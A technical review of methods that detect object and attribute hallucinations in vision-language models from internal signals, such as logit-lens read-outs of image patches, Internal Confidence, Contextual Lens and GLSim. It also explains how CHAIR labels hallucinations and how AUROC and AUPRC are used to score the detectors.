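# Internal text-image agreement signals as detectors of multimodal hallucination

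## What is a multimodal hallucination, and where inside a model could text and image agree?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text in reply, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the image. Sometimes the reply mentions things that the image does not contain, which is usually called hallucination. This matters most when the reader cannot check the image, as with descriptions for blind users, or when a wrong word can cause serious harm, as in radiology.

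Researchers have built many detectors for multimodal hallucination. Some check the output by questioning the model again about each object, or by giving the picture and caption to a second model. Others need access to the model's weights, because they use the values inside the model as it writes to measure how far its representation of a word agrees with its representation of the image. These internal signals take little extra compute, since the model computes most of the values anyway. It is much less obvious whether this kind of agreement shows that a statement is true of the picture.

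*GLSIM* (Park and Li, 2025) illustrates most of the difficulty with a photograph of a birthday party that has a cake but no table. The VLM's description of the photo includes a "dining table".

### True of the world, true of the image, produced because of the image

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination broadly: a VLM hallucinates when it generates text that is inaccurate or inconsistent with the image. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the errors into three forms and illustrates them with one image description. The description mentions "some benches and a fence" that are not in the image (an object, or "category", hallucination), gives some blossoms the wrong colour (attribute), and has people "standing around her, watching" when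 the people are in the image but not arranged that way (relation).

Researchers classify these errors differently. Bai and colleagues count a wrong number of objects as an attribute error, while Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, count it as an object error. If a caption places a cup on a table and the cup is elsewhere, that is a relation error for Bai and colleagues, a "scene-level" error for Chen, Min and colleagues, and an attribute error in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Two published rates of "attribute hallucination" may therefore not measure the same thing. Invented objects cause less disagreement, which is one reason most detection work sticks to objects. Another is that labels for attribute and relation errors are harder to get. Park and Li had no proper benchmark for testing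 their detector on these errors, so they used GPT-4o to mark the errors in captions of 500 images.

(Leaving something out is also a way for a caption to fail, and Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, include omissions in their definition. Most authors don't. A detector that scores the words of a caption could not find an omission in any case.)

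All these definitions compare the text with the image, but a statement can also be wrong about the world. Chen, Min and colleagues distinguish *faithfulness* hallucinations, which conflict with the image, from *factuality* hallucinations, which conflict with established knowledge. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) adopts the same split. Chen, Min and colleagues' example of a factuality hallucination is a model that mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. The distinction is not always clear, because interpreting an image often takes knowledge. They also count it as a factuality hallucination when a model calls lungs healthy in a chest X-ray that shows COVID-19, but a radiologist would surely say that this report conflicts with the image too.

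The party photo shows why the distinction is still useful. The room may well have had a table just outside the frame, in which case "There was a table at the party" would be true even though the photo doesn't support it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses the term *extrinsic* hallucination for a mention that the image can neither confirm nor rule out, and *intrinsic* hallucination for a mention of an object that is definitely absent.

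Now suppose the table is in full view. The model may write "dining table" because it has registered the table, or because descriptions of parties usually include one. The sentence is true either way, but in the second case it didn't depend on seeing the table, and the model would have written it about a party without one. An image can also cause a false mention. In another of Park and Li's examples, a model reports a handbag in a scene with a motorcycle, probably because the leather seat looks like one. A mention is *grounded* only when the image both supports it and led the model to produce it.

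It is harder to establish why a model hallucinated than whether its output is false. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues made an early attempt in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which model's predictions a captioner's errors resembled. One captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" where there was no fork. The text-only model predicted fork, spoon and bowl for the last word, while the image-only model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, so the fork seems to have come from the preceding words. Chen, Yang and colleagues use a more direct test on modern VLMs. They keep the caption, replace the photo with a blank grey image, and check whether the model still predicts the same word. If it does, the model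 did not need the picture to predict that word. If the prediction changes, the picture had some influence, though language may also have contributed.

### One caption, step by step

Park and Li describe the typical VLM as three components in a row. The first is a vision encoder, often CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. It divides the photo into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. The second, a small network called the projector, maps these vectors into the space in which the third, a language model, represents its words. The mapped vectors are called visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM used in much of the detection work, has 576 per image. The instruction "Describe this image in detail." also becomes a sequence of vectors in this space, and the language model receives the two sequences joined together.

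The language model is a stack of decoder layers, 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. At each layer, every position in the sequence, whether for an image patch or a word, has one vector, called its hidden state. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes nonnegative weights that add up to 1 over that position and the earlier ones, then uses them to average the information from those positions. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own weights. The layer then transforms each position separately and passes the results to the next layer.

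After the last layer, the vocabulary layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The result is $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, the probability of the next token $y_t$ given the input $x$ (image and instruction) and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$. The model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again.

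Suppose a model has captioned an image as far as "A family gathers round a birthday cake on a". Its next word depends on both the 576 visual tokens and the words "cake on a", and the computation doesn't record how much each contributed. The model writes "dining table". Those words then become input, with hidden states at every layer, and later words can build on them.

Some VLMs are built differently. Bai and colleagues describe how MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP collect visual information through a set of learned query vectors, so a token no longer stands for one particular patch. Fuyu-8B, which they also describe, feeds patches to the language model without a pretrained vision encoder. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that InstructBLIP uses the instruction when computing its image representations, and that InternVL2 uses a pretrained language model as its adaptor. In such models, language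 has shaped the image representations before they are compared with words.

### Where a word can meet the image

Internal signals fall into four families, which draw on different parts of the model. A *vocabulary read-out* applies the vocabulary layer to the hidden states of the visual tokens to check whether the word "table" already scores highly at any image patch. *Vector similarity* compares the hidden state of the written word with hidden states on the image side. An *attention* signal adds up the attention weights from the word's position to the image. A *trained probe* is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples which patterns in the hidden states or attention go with hallucination.

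The read-out rests on a technique called the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for models of text only. Normally $W_U$ meets only the hidden state of the last layer. The logit lens applies it earlier. For visual token $i$ at layer $l$, with hidden state $h_l(v_i)$, Park and Li compute

$$\text{softmax}\big(h_l(v_i)\cdot W_U\big)[o],$$

where the bracket picks out the probability of the object word $o$. With 576 visual tokens and 32 layers there are 18,432 places to look for "table" in a single photo.

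Cosine similarity needs no vocabulary. It divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

so that only direction counts. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96; (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. The hidden states of a VLM have thousands of components, but the arithmetic is the same.

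These vectors also differ in what information they can contain. Attention runs only backwards, and the image precedes the caption, so the hidden states of the visual tokens are final before the model writes its first word. A read-out from them can reflect how the encoder and the layers have processed the whole scene, but it can't reflect the caption. The last token of the instruction has access to the entire image but none of the caption, and Park and Li use it as a summary of the scene. The hidden state of "dining" has access to the image, the instruction and the earlier caption words "birthday cake on a", so if it resembles the image side, the resemblance may have come through the other words.

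Standard training doesn't directly reward agreement either. In the usual first stage, according to Bai and colleagues, the encoder and the language model stay frozen and only the interface between them is trained, most often with a loss on the generated text. That loss rewards correct captions, but it has no term that rewards a patch of tablecloth for having a hidden state close to that of "table". Some models add a loss for matching images with text. Where agreement does appear, it is mostly a by-product of learning to write captions, and only experiments can show how much to expect at each layer.

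Park and Li's two measures of text-image agreement give different results for "dining table" on the party photo, which contains no table. The scene-level score, which compares the object word with the last instruction token, is high, likely because parties and tables often occur together in training data. The patch-level score, which uses only the patches most relevant to the word, is correctly low in this case.

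### How researchers score a detector

Testing a detector requires knowing which mentions are hallucinations. Nearly everyone takes these labels from CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018. It uses COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs for which people have outlined objects from 80 classes and written captions. CHAIR splits the model's caption into words, makes them singular, and maps them to the 80 classes through a list of synonyms ("player" counts as a person). It handles compounds separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. A class counts as hallucinated if the model's caption mentions it but neither the outlines nor the human captions include it.

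In its original use CHAIR gives two rates:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}.$$

One captioner described a picture as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the picture had no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is wrong, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) interprets CHAIR<sub>i</sub> as the probability that an object the model mentions is a hallucination, which makes it the base rate for work on detectors. Detectors also need a label for each mention. *MetaToken* (2024), for example, labels a hallucinated object 1 and a true one 0.

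COCO's annotators outlined dining tables, but people also use "table" for coffee tables and side tables, so with the outlines alone CHAIR would count a visible coffee table as a hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore added the human captions. They needed the outlines too, because people leave out much of what is in a scene. Using either source alone inflated the measured hallucination rate. Nearly all of the captioning models they tested hallucinated dining tables more often than any other object, though some of those cases may be errors in the labels.

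CHAIR has other gaps. It misses an invented balloon because balloons are not among its 80 object classes. Chen, Yang and colleagues observe that it also misses counting errors, such as a caption that mentions two people when the picture shows one. It flags words in passages that assert nothing about the picture. It also checks only whether a mention is true of the image, so a detector gets full credit for accepting "table" when the image contains a table, even if the model produced the word from learned word patterns rather than from the image.

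A detector gives every mention a score. (For a word of several tokens, Park and Li and also Chen, Yang and colleagues take the first token, and if the caption repeats an object they score only the first mention.) Turning scores into verdicts takes a threshold, and the standard measures avoid choosing one. Take a caption that names six objects, two of them absent, with these invented scores for how suspect each mention is:

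| Mention | Suspicion | In the image? |
|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.80 | yes |
| dining table | 0.70 | no |
| chair | 0.60 | no |
| bottle | 0.40 | yes |
| cake | 0.20 | yes |
| person | 0.10 | yes |

AUROC is the chance that the detector rates a random hallucinated mention as more suspect than a random real one. The 2 hallucinated and 4 real mentions here make 8 pairs. The detector rates both the table and the chair as more suspect than the bottle, the cake and the person, but not the cup. It therefore gets 6 of the 8 pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

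AUPRC is based on precision, the share of flagged mentions that are hallucinations. One way to compute it is to go down the list from the most suspect mention and average the precision at each hallucination. Precision is 1/2 at the dining table and 2/3 at the chair, so the average is 0.58. A detector that guesses would get about 0.33 on a large set with this mix, because a third of the mentions are hallucinations.

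The calculations above treat hallucinations as the *positive* class, the thing to find. We could instead treat the real objects as positive and read the same list from the bottom. Precision is then 1 at the person, the cake and the bottle, and 4/6 at the cup, which averages to 0.92. AUROC is still 0.75 because the eight pairs are the same. The same detector with the same scores therefore has an AUPRC of 0.58 or 0.92, depending on which class is called positive. The AUPRC expected from random guessing also changes, from 0.33 to 0.67.

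Park and Li report an AUPRC of 94.2% for their detector, GLSim, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, while Chen, Yang and colleagues report 60.7% for the same detector and model. The scores differ because Park and Li count real objects as positive and Chen, Yang and colleagues count hallucinated ones. Both teams captioned 5,000 random COCO validation images and used the same GLSim settings, and their AUROCs are almost identical, at 83.7% and 83.5%. Park and Li's data contained 14,910 real objects and 4,121 hallucinated ones, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 78%. In the other study, it would give 25.1%.

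A high guessing level inflates AUPRC, especially for weak detectors. In Park and Li's comparison, the probability that the model assigned to the word has an AUPRC of 84.9 but an AUROC of only 63.7. AUPRC is also hard to compare between datasets, because the guessing level varies. GLSim's AUPRC drops from 94.2 on COCO to 74.6 on Objects365, but hallucinations are much more common in Objects365, so the guessing level also falls, from 78 to 59. AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations, falls from 83.7 to 72.6. AUPRC is more useful for judging how far to trust a warning when hallucinations are the positive class. By that measure, GLSim's precision on COCO, averaged over thresholds, is about 61%.

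## Can the image patches be read out as the word the model wrote?

When a photo shows a cake, some of its visual tokens may already favour the word "cake" before the model has written anything. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, built a detector on this idea and called its score Internal Confidence. The detector applies the logit lens to every visual token at every layer, looks up the probability of the object word each time, and keeps the highest value:

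$$c_o=\max_{\substack{1\le l\le L\\ 1\le i\le n}}\ \text{softmax}\big(h_l(v_i)\cdot W_U\big)[o],$$

where $n$ is the number of visual tokens and $L$ the number of layers. A low $c_o$ makes the mention suspect. If the object's name has several tokens, Jiang and colleagues use whichever token scores highest.

Here is an invented example with three patches of the party photo, two layers, and a vocabulary of just three words: "cake", "table" and "the". At layer 2, the patch with icing on it has scores of 4, 2 and 1 for these words. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides by the total of 64.7. The probabilities are 0.84 for "cake", 0.11 for "table" and 0.04 for "the". Repeating this for the other patches and layers might give:

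| Patch | "cake", layer 1 | "cake", layer 2 | "table", layer 1 | "table", layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Face | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Checked shirt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

So $c_o$ is 0.84 for "cake" and 0.35 for "table". On LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues treat an object as hallucinated if its score is below 0.1, so both words pass, although the photo has no table. "Table" passes because of one shirt that looks a bit like a tablecloth. The other five values for "table" average 0.04.

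### The original evidence

Jiang and colleagues first computed the score for all 80 COCO classes on 5,000 photos and found it was generally higher for objects in the photo than for absent ones. They then tested it on objects the models had mentioned in captions, where its AUROC was 83 on InstructBLIP and 68 on LLaVA-1.5. Their baseline, the probability the model gave the word when writing it, scored 55 and 47. That comparison probably overstates Internal Confidence's advantage. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and Li measured 63.7 for a very similar baseline and Chen, Yang and colleagues measured 72.4, which reduces the lead from 21 points to 9 and 6, respectively.

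The word's high probabilities also tend to fall on the patches that show the object. A general impression that the scene is a party could not locate the cake in this way. Keeping the highest probability for each patch gives a map of where in the image the word is probable. Jiang and colleagues used such maps to outline objects in ImageNet photos and classified 76.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 67.3% for maps of the same model's attention.

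All of this is correlational. To find out whether the visual tokens affect what the model writes, Jiang and colleagues edited them. Their method, ProjectAway, runs the object's name through the language model and takes the hidden state $t$ of its last token. It then changes every visual token $v$ that has a positive dot product with $t$:

$$v' = v-\alpha\,\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this removes exactly the part of $v$ that points along $t$. On LLaVA-1.5, Jiang and colleagues edited layer 19 and had the model caption the photo again. When they targeted one object at a time, 86.0% of the hallucinated objects disappeared from the caption but only 6.9% of the real ones. On InstructBLIP the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%. They infer that hallucinated objects are more weakly represented in the visual tokens.

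The experiment shows that changes at the image positions can change which objects the model mentions. It is weaker evidence that those positions caused the hallucination. For LLaVA-1.5 the team set $\alpha$ to 3.5, although $\alpha=1$ is enough to remove the word's direction $t$ from the image token $v$. If $v$ is (3, 4) and $t$ is (1, 0), $\alpha=1$ gives (0, 4), but $\alpha=3.5$ gives (−7.5, 4), which points away from the word. Such an edit might suppress a mention that came mostly from the preceding words. The edit also uses the word's hidden state, whereas Internal Confidence uses the word's column in $W_U$, so the experiment tests a related direction rather than the score itself.

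The edited captions still contained more hallucinations than the 86% suggests. When the team targeted all of a caption's hallucinations at once, 72.8% of them disappeared, but the total number of hallucinated objects fell by only 23%, from 4,372 to 3,348, evidently because the new captions contained many new hallucinations.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner causal test by replacing some of the visual tokens entering LLaVA-1.5's language model with an average visual token. Replacing the object's own patches and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens, removed the object from the description in 72% of cases, compared with 2% when they replaced 40 random tokens. They had discarded photos where the model still named the object after they covered it with noise, so the result applies only to objects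 that the model needed to see. For those objects, the information is mostly at or next to the object's patches, as a read-out would require.

### Later measurements

Other teams have since tried Internal Confidence on more models, among them Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*. These are the AUROCs for captions of COCO photos:

| Model | Jiang and colleagues | Park and Li | Chen, Yang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
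|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 83 | – | 88.1 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68 | 72.9 | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | – | – | 77.1 | – |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | – | – | – | 72.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | – | – | 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | – | 69.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | – | – | 66.1 |

Park and Li report nearly the same GLSim result for LLaVA-1.5-7B as Chen, Yang and colleagues, but the two groups' Internal Confidence results differ by nearly 6 points. One possible reason is that Chen, Yang and colleagues scored only the first token of a word, while Park and Li kept each baseline's original settings.

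The score works less well on the Qwen models, and outside captioning it can be barely better than guessing. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, Wen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 73.7 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 53.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Guessing would give 50.

### Are visual tokens readable as words?

Qwen's visual tokens may be harder to read with the vocabulary layer. Neo and colleagues took COCO photos with a large object and counted how many of the object's patches had its class name as their top word. At the best layer for each photo, usually about three quarters of the way through the model, an average of 23.7% of the patches did in LLaVA-1.5, compared with 6.5% in Qwen2-VL-2B, an older and smaller relative of the Qwen models above.

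This test is strict, and some patches fail it because they read out as something more specific than the word the model wrote. On a photo of a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found patches that read as "diam" (presumably the start of "diamond") and "cross". Jiang and colleagues suspect the same problem occurs with people. A patch may read as "skier", "doctor" or "girl", which leaves little probability for "person", so a caption that correctly mentions a person could get a low score.

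Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, used a more lenient test on 15 VLMs. They asked GPT-5 whether any of a patch's top five words related to the patch or to something elsewhere in the image. Even so, the logit lens made an average of only 24% of visual tokens interpretable across models and layers. The share was low in early layers and much higher in late ones, reaching 60–80% in some models.

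Their own method compares each visual token with the hidden states of words in context, taken from about 3 million captions, and reports the nearest matches. It does not use the vocabulary layer. With this method, 68% of the tokens were interpretable. Much of what the logit lens misses therefore seems to be in the visual tokens already, in a form that $W_U$ does not decode.

That makes sense because training fits $W_U$ to predict the next word, which need not be the word for what a patch shows. In an example from Krojer and colleagues with an image of printed text, their method gives "couch" where the logit lens gives "potato".

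A word read out from a patch is also not always evidence about the image. On a photo of a bunch of apples, Neo and colleagues found numbers at background patches, as if the model had stored a count there. When they replaced those tokens, the description did not change and the numbers still appeared in the read-out, so the numbers may be a by-product of the language model's processing. Krojer and colleagues did not study whether the words they recover influence what a VLM writes.

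Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argue that visual tokens also carry general statistics of language. They found the main directions along which caption embeddings vary, which were nearly the same across several caption datasets, and removed those directions from the visual tokens. A simple classifier could then identify the COCO objects in a photo more accurately. In photos that had a dining table but lacked objects that often go with one, such as cups and bottles, the removal more than halved the rate at which the model hallucinated the missing objects. If Saini and colleagues are right, a patch of table could be read out as "cup" when the photo contains no cup, and that would count as support under Internal Confidence.

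### How the score goes wrong

Taking the maximum over so many values risks picking up a high one by chance. If each of LLaVA-1.5's 18,432 combinations of patch and layer had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold for an absent object, at least one would pass 84% of the time. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens change very little from layer to layer, so the combinations are far from independent. With only 576 independent chances, one per patch, the figure would be about 6%. The true rate depends on the model and the object, but Park and Li show hallucinated objects with high Internal Confidence at irrelevant patches.

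Averaging over the whole image would not be a good fix, because the average would be low for real objects too. A cup may cover only a patch or two, and even a large object's patches mostly do not read out as its name. As a compromise, GLSim picks the 32 patches where the word is most probable and then compares hidden states.

The score is also not the probability that the object is in the image, although it looks like one. Jiang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.1 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.2 for InstructBLIP, 0.3 for Cambrian-1 and 0.4 for LLaVA-NeXT. Anyone using the detector on a new model has to find a new cut-off.

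The score also ignores the sentence around the word, as does any read-out from the visual tokens. "Cup" gets the same score in "a cup on the table", "three cups on the table" and "a cup on the floor" if the tokeniser splits the word the same way. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the logit lens is limited beyond simple object errors. Its Contextual Lens compares hidden states from the middle layers instead.

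Ignoring the caption has an advantage, though. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that Internal Confidence was the only one of five internal signals that did not depend on how late in the caption a word came. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, its performance fell to chance or below when they replaced the photo with a blank image. Adding it to a combination of the other four signals and word position raised the AUPRC on that model from 61 to 66.

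A search of the whole image can miss errors, most clearly with colours. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, describe a VLM that calls a red traffic light green. A street scene may well have trees or a green sign, and one such patch could give "green" a high score even though it shows the wrong object. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) combines the logit lens with attention to the image, which is one way to narrow the search.

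Veikherman and colleagues look only at patches inside the object's annotated outline. They also replace the probability of "red" with the share of rival colours that rank below it in the read-out. This can help because a patch of the traffic light might give "light" or "traffic" a higher probability than any colour, leaving "red" with a tiny probability even if it ranked well above "green". A small classifier combines the rankings from all layers. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, it recognised the right colour with an AUROC of 97, against 79 for Internal Confidence restricted to the same patches. For telling an object's own region from the rest of the image, the AUROCs were 90 and 53.

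Some of that gain probably comes from fitting a weight for each layer, which Internal Confidence does not do. The method also needs someone to outline the object first. Still, the visual tokens clearly contain much more information than the largest probability captures.

Image patches often contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. Veikherman and colleagues detected both the object and its correct colour, material or shape in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. After accounting for their classifier's mistakes, they estimated that the true shares were at least 77.5% and 61.0%. These lower bounds rely on an assumption about how the classifier responds when they add noise to the object. Increasing the model's attention to the object corrected 25.2% of these errors, compared with 12% of the errors where they had detected no such evidence.

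This helps catch errors, since the visual tokens often contain evidence against the wrong word. It is less useful for showing that a correct word is grounded in the image. If a model can write "green" while its visual tokens favour "red", it can also write "red" from language patterns alone while the tokens happen to favour "red" too. Internal Confidence would then be high whether or not the model had used the patches.

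## Does similarity between hidden vectors show that a word is grounded?

If a VLM wrongly calls a ball blue, a read-out from the image patches can still support that colour because something else in the photo, such as a patch of sky, is blue. Phukan and colleagues instead use the hidden state of the written word "blue", because attention has mixed information from the question into it. Ideally, this state represents the blue of a ball, which a patch of sky should not match well.

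Their detector, Contextual Lens, therefore compares hidden states directly. It averages the hidden states of the answer's $k$ tokens at one layer, $l_T$, and takes the highest cosine similarity with any visual token at another layer, $l_I$:

$$s_{\text{CL}}=\max_{1\le i\le n}\ \cos\Big(\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_{l_T}(y_j),\ h_{l_I}(v_i)\Big).$$

Low similarity makes the answer suspect. Context seems to affect the comparison. When a model answers "brown", the best-matching patches depend on whether the question was about a doll or a pillow.

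### Actions, attributes and text in images

Phukan and colleagues tested the detector on HQH, a benchmark of open questions with short answers. They used seven categories of 500 questions each, half for choosing the two layers and half for testing. The figures below are average precision, the same measure as AUPRC, for Qwen2-VL-7B:

| Question about | Guessing | Logit lens | Output probability | Contextual Lens |
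|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 60.4 | 63.6 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Attributes | 81.2 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 91.1 |
| Comparisons | 54.8 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 68.5 |
| Counts | 80.4 | 86.0 | 95.6 | 88.9 |
| Environment | 60.0 | 46.5 | 63.3 | 68.2 |
| Relations | 59.2 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| Text in the image | 74.0 | 79.3 | 86.0 | 87.1 |

Contextual Lens beat the logit lens in every category, and it beat the probability the model gave its own answer in all but counting. Its lead over output probability was large for comparisons (such as which of two objects is bigger) and attributes, but less than a point for relations, which are mostly spatial. Counting is hard for this method because there is no particular reason for a patch that shows a car to resemble the word "two". In one failure on a question about the number of people, the answers "3" and "2" matched similar patches and scored 0.891 and 0.892.

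The results are weaker for the second model, InternLM-XComposer2, where Contextual Lens clearly beat output probability only for comparisons (62.3 to 56.3). The two were within a point of each other for actions, attributes and relations, and output probability scored higher in the other three categories, by as much as 8 points for text in the image. With 250 test questions per category, a difference of a point or two doesn't mean much.

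The choice of layers can also affect the results. When the team picked InternLM's layers for each category using only the other six, most results barely changed, but the score for text in the image fell from 77.2 to 74.4, close to the 74.0 from guessing.

The same similarities can help locate the evidence for an answer in the image. Phukan and colleagues average the hidden states in every possible rectangle of patches, compare each average with the answer's hidden states, and keep the rectangle that matches best. On two datasets where people had marked the region that supports each answer, these boxes were often much more precise than maps made with the logit lens. But they tended to cover only part of the region, particularly in photos taken by people with visual impairments. For a question about colour, a small patch of the right colour can be the best match.

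### GLSim: choose the patches first

Park and Li adapted Contextual Lens to captions by using the hidden state of one object word in place of a whole answer. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO, it had an AUROC of 75.4, only 2.5 points above Internal Confidence. The gap is probably small partly because both methods take a maximum over all the patches.

Their own detector, GLSim, first narrows down the patches. It applies the logit lens to every visual token at one layer $l$ and keeps the $K$ patches where the object word $o$ is most probable. Call this set $\mathcal I(o)$. The local score is the average cosine similarity between these patches and the hidden state of the word at layer $l'$:

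$$s_{\text{local}}=\frac1K\sum_{v_i\in\mathcal I(o)}\cos\big(h_l(v_i),\,h_{l'}(o)\big).$$

The global score compares the same word with the last token of the instruction, $t_{\text{last}}$, which serves as a summary of the scene:

$$s_{\text{global}}=\cos\big(h_l(t_{\text{last}}),\,h_{l'}(o)\big).$$

GLSim is a weighted sum of the two:

$$s_{\text{GLSim}}=w\,s_{\text{global}}+(1-w)\,s_{\text{local}}.$$

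For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Park and Li set $l=32$, $l'=31$, $K=32$ and $w=0.6$.

This invented example adds a fourth patch to the earlier party photo and uses hidden states with only two components. The word "cake" has the hidden state (4, 3), "table" has (0, 1), and the last instruction token has (3, 4).

| Patch | Hidden state | Read-out for "cake" | Read-out for "table" | Cosine with "cake" | Cosine with "table" |
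|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icing | (1, 0) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Candles | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Checked shirt | (−4, 3) | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.28 | 0.60 |
| Face | (4, −3) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.60 |

With $K=2$, GLSim picks the icing and the candles for "cake", so the local score is (0.80 + 0.96)/2 = 0.88. For "table" it picks the shirt and the icing, which gives (0.60 + 0.00)/2 = 0.30. The global scores are 0.96 for "cake" and 0.80 for "table", since a table fits a party quite well. The final scores are

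$$0.6\times0.96+0.4\times0.88=0.93\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6\times0.80+0.4\times0.30=0.60.$$

A cut-off of 0.7 would accept "cake" and flag "table". Contextual Lens would give "table" a score of 0.80 based on the candle patch, although the read-out probability of "table" there is only 0.01. GLSim does not use that patch when it scores "table".

In this example, the local score alone would separate the two words even better. Park and Li include the global score for cases like the invented handbag in the motorcycle scene, where the leather seat made the local score misleading.

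These are their AUROCs for captions, with their version of Contextual Lens for comparison:

| Model | Contextual Lens, COCO | GLSim, COCO | Contextual Lens, Objects365 | GLSim, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.4 | 83.7 | 63.2 | 72.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 78.7 | 84.8 | 62.1 | 70.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 70.2 | 74.8 |
| Shikra | 69.5 | 83.0 | 59.6 | 69.7 |

GLSim scores highest in every comparison, but all of the scores drop on Objects365, which has 365 object classes instead of 80. On that dataset, the second-best method for LLaVA-1.5-7B is Internal Confidence, which scores 68.7, about 4 points below GLSim.

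### Which parts of GLSim matter?

Much depends on how the detector picks its patches. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and COCO, Park and Li compared three ways of choosing the 32:

| Patches chosen by | Local score alone | Full GLSim |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from the word | 66.3 | 79.4 |
| Cosine similarity with the word | 76.2 | 80.7 |
| Logit lens | 78.8 | 83.7 |

The global score alone gets 79.3, so patches chosen by attention add almost nothing to it. High attention often fell on irrelevant parts of the image. Cosine similarity found the objects more reliably but also picked out some background. The logit lens probably helps because it is a partly independent check. A patch's similarity counts only if its vocabulary read-out also favours the word.

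Using 32 patches instead of the single best one raised the local score from 76.5 to 78.8 and GLSim from 82.0 to 83.7. Performance fell beyond 32 patches (16 for Shikra), presumably because the extra patches had less to do with the object. Any fixed number of patches $K$ is a compromise because objects differ in size. The 32 patches cover about 6% of the image, which is far too much for a distant cup and too little for a sofa that fills the frame.

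Giving more weight to patches with a higher read-out probability lowered the local score to 75.8, below the result for one patch. The read-out seems useful for choosing patches, but less useful for weighting them.

The global score also depends on the choice of summary. Using the last instruction token gave 79.3, compared with 71.3 for averaging the similarity over all the visual tokens and 65.9 for using only the last visual token. The score also works with Euclidean distance in place of cosine similarity, which gave 84.0 instead of 83.7 on LLaVA and 81.3 instead of 83.0 on Shikra.

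GLSim, which Park and Li call training-free, does not require training a classifier. But they chose the layers, $K$ and $w$ on a separate validation set, so the detector still needs some labelled captions for each model.

On the captions of 500 images that GPT-4o had labelled for other errors, GLSim had AUROCs of 77.2 for attributes and 70.0 for relations with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Internal Confidence had 74.2 and 69.4. These results are hard to reconcile with Phukan and colleagues' finding that the logit lens performs close to chance on such errors. The difference may be because Park and Li averaged the scores over whole phrases such as "a red car". If some of the phrases labelled as errors also named an object that wasn't in the image, a detector could catch them even if its score didn't reflect the attribute or relation.

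### The instruction's own hidden states

*Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses every token of the instruction, whereas GLSim uses only the last. Lai, Lu and colleagues applied the logit lens to the hidden states of "Please describe the image in detail." and found words related to the image. For a photo of a baseball game, these included "Baseball" and "MLB". All the instruction tokens can attend to the image but not to the caption.

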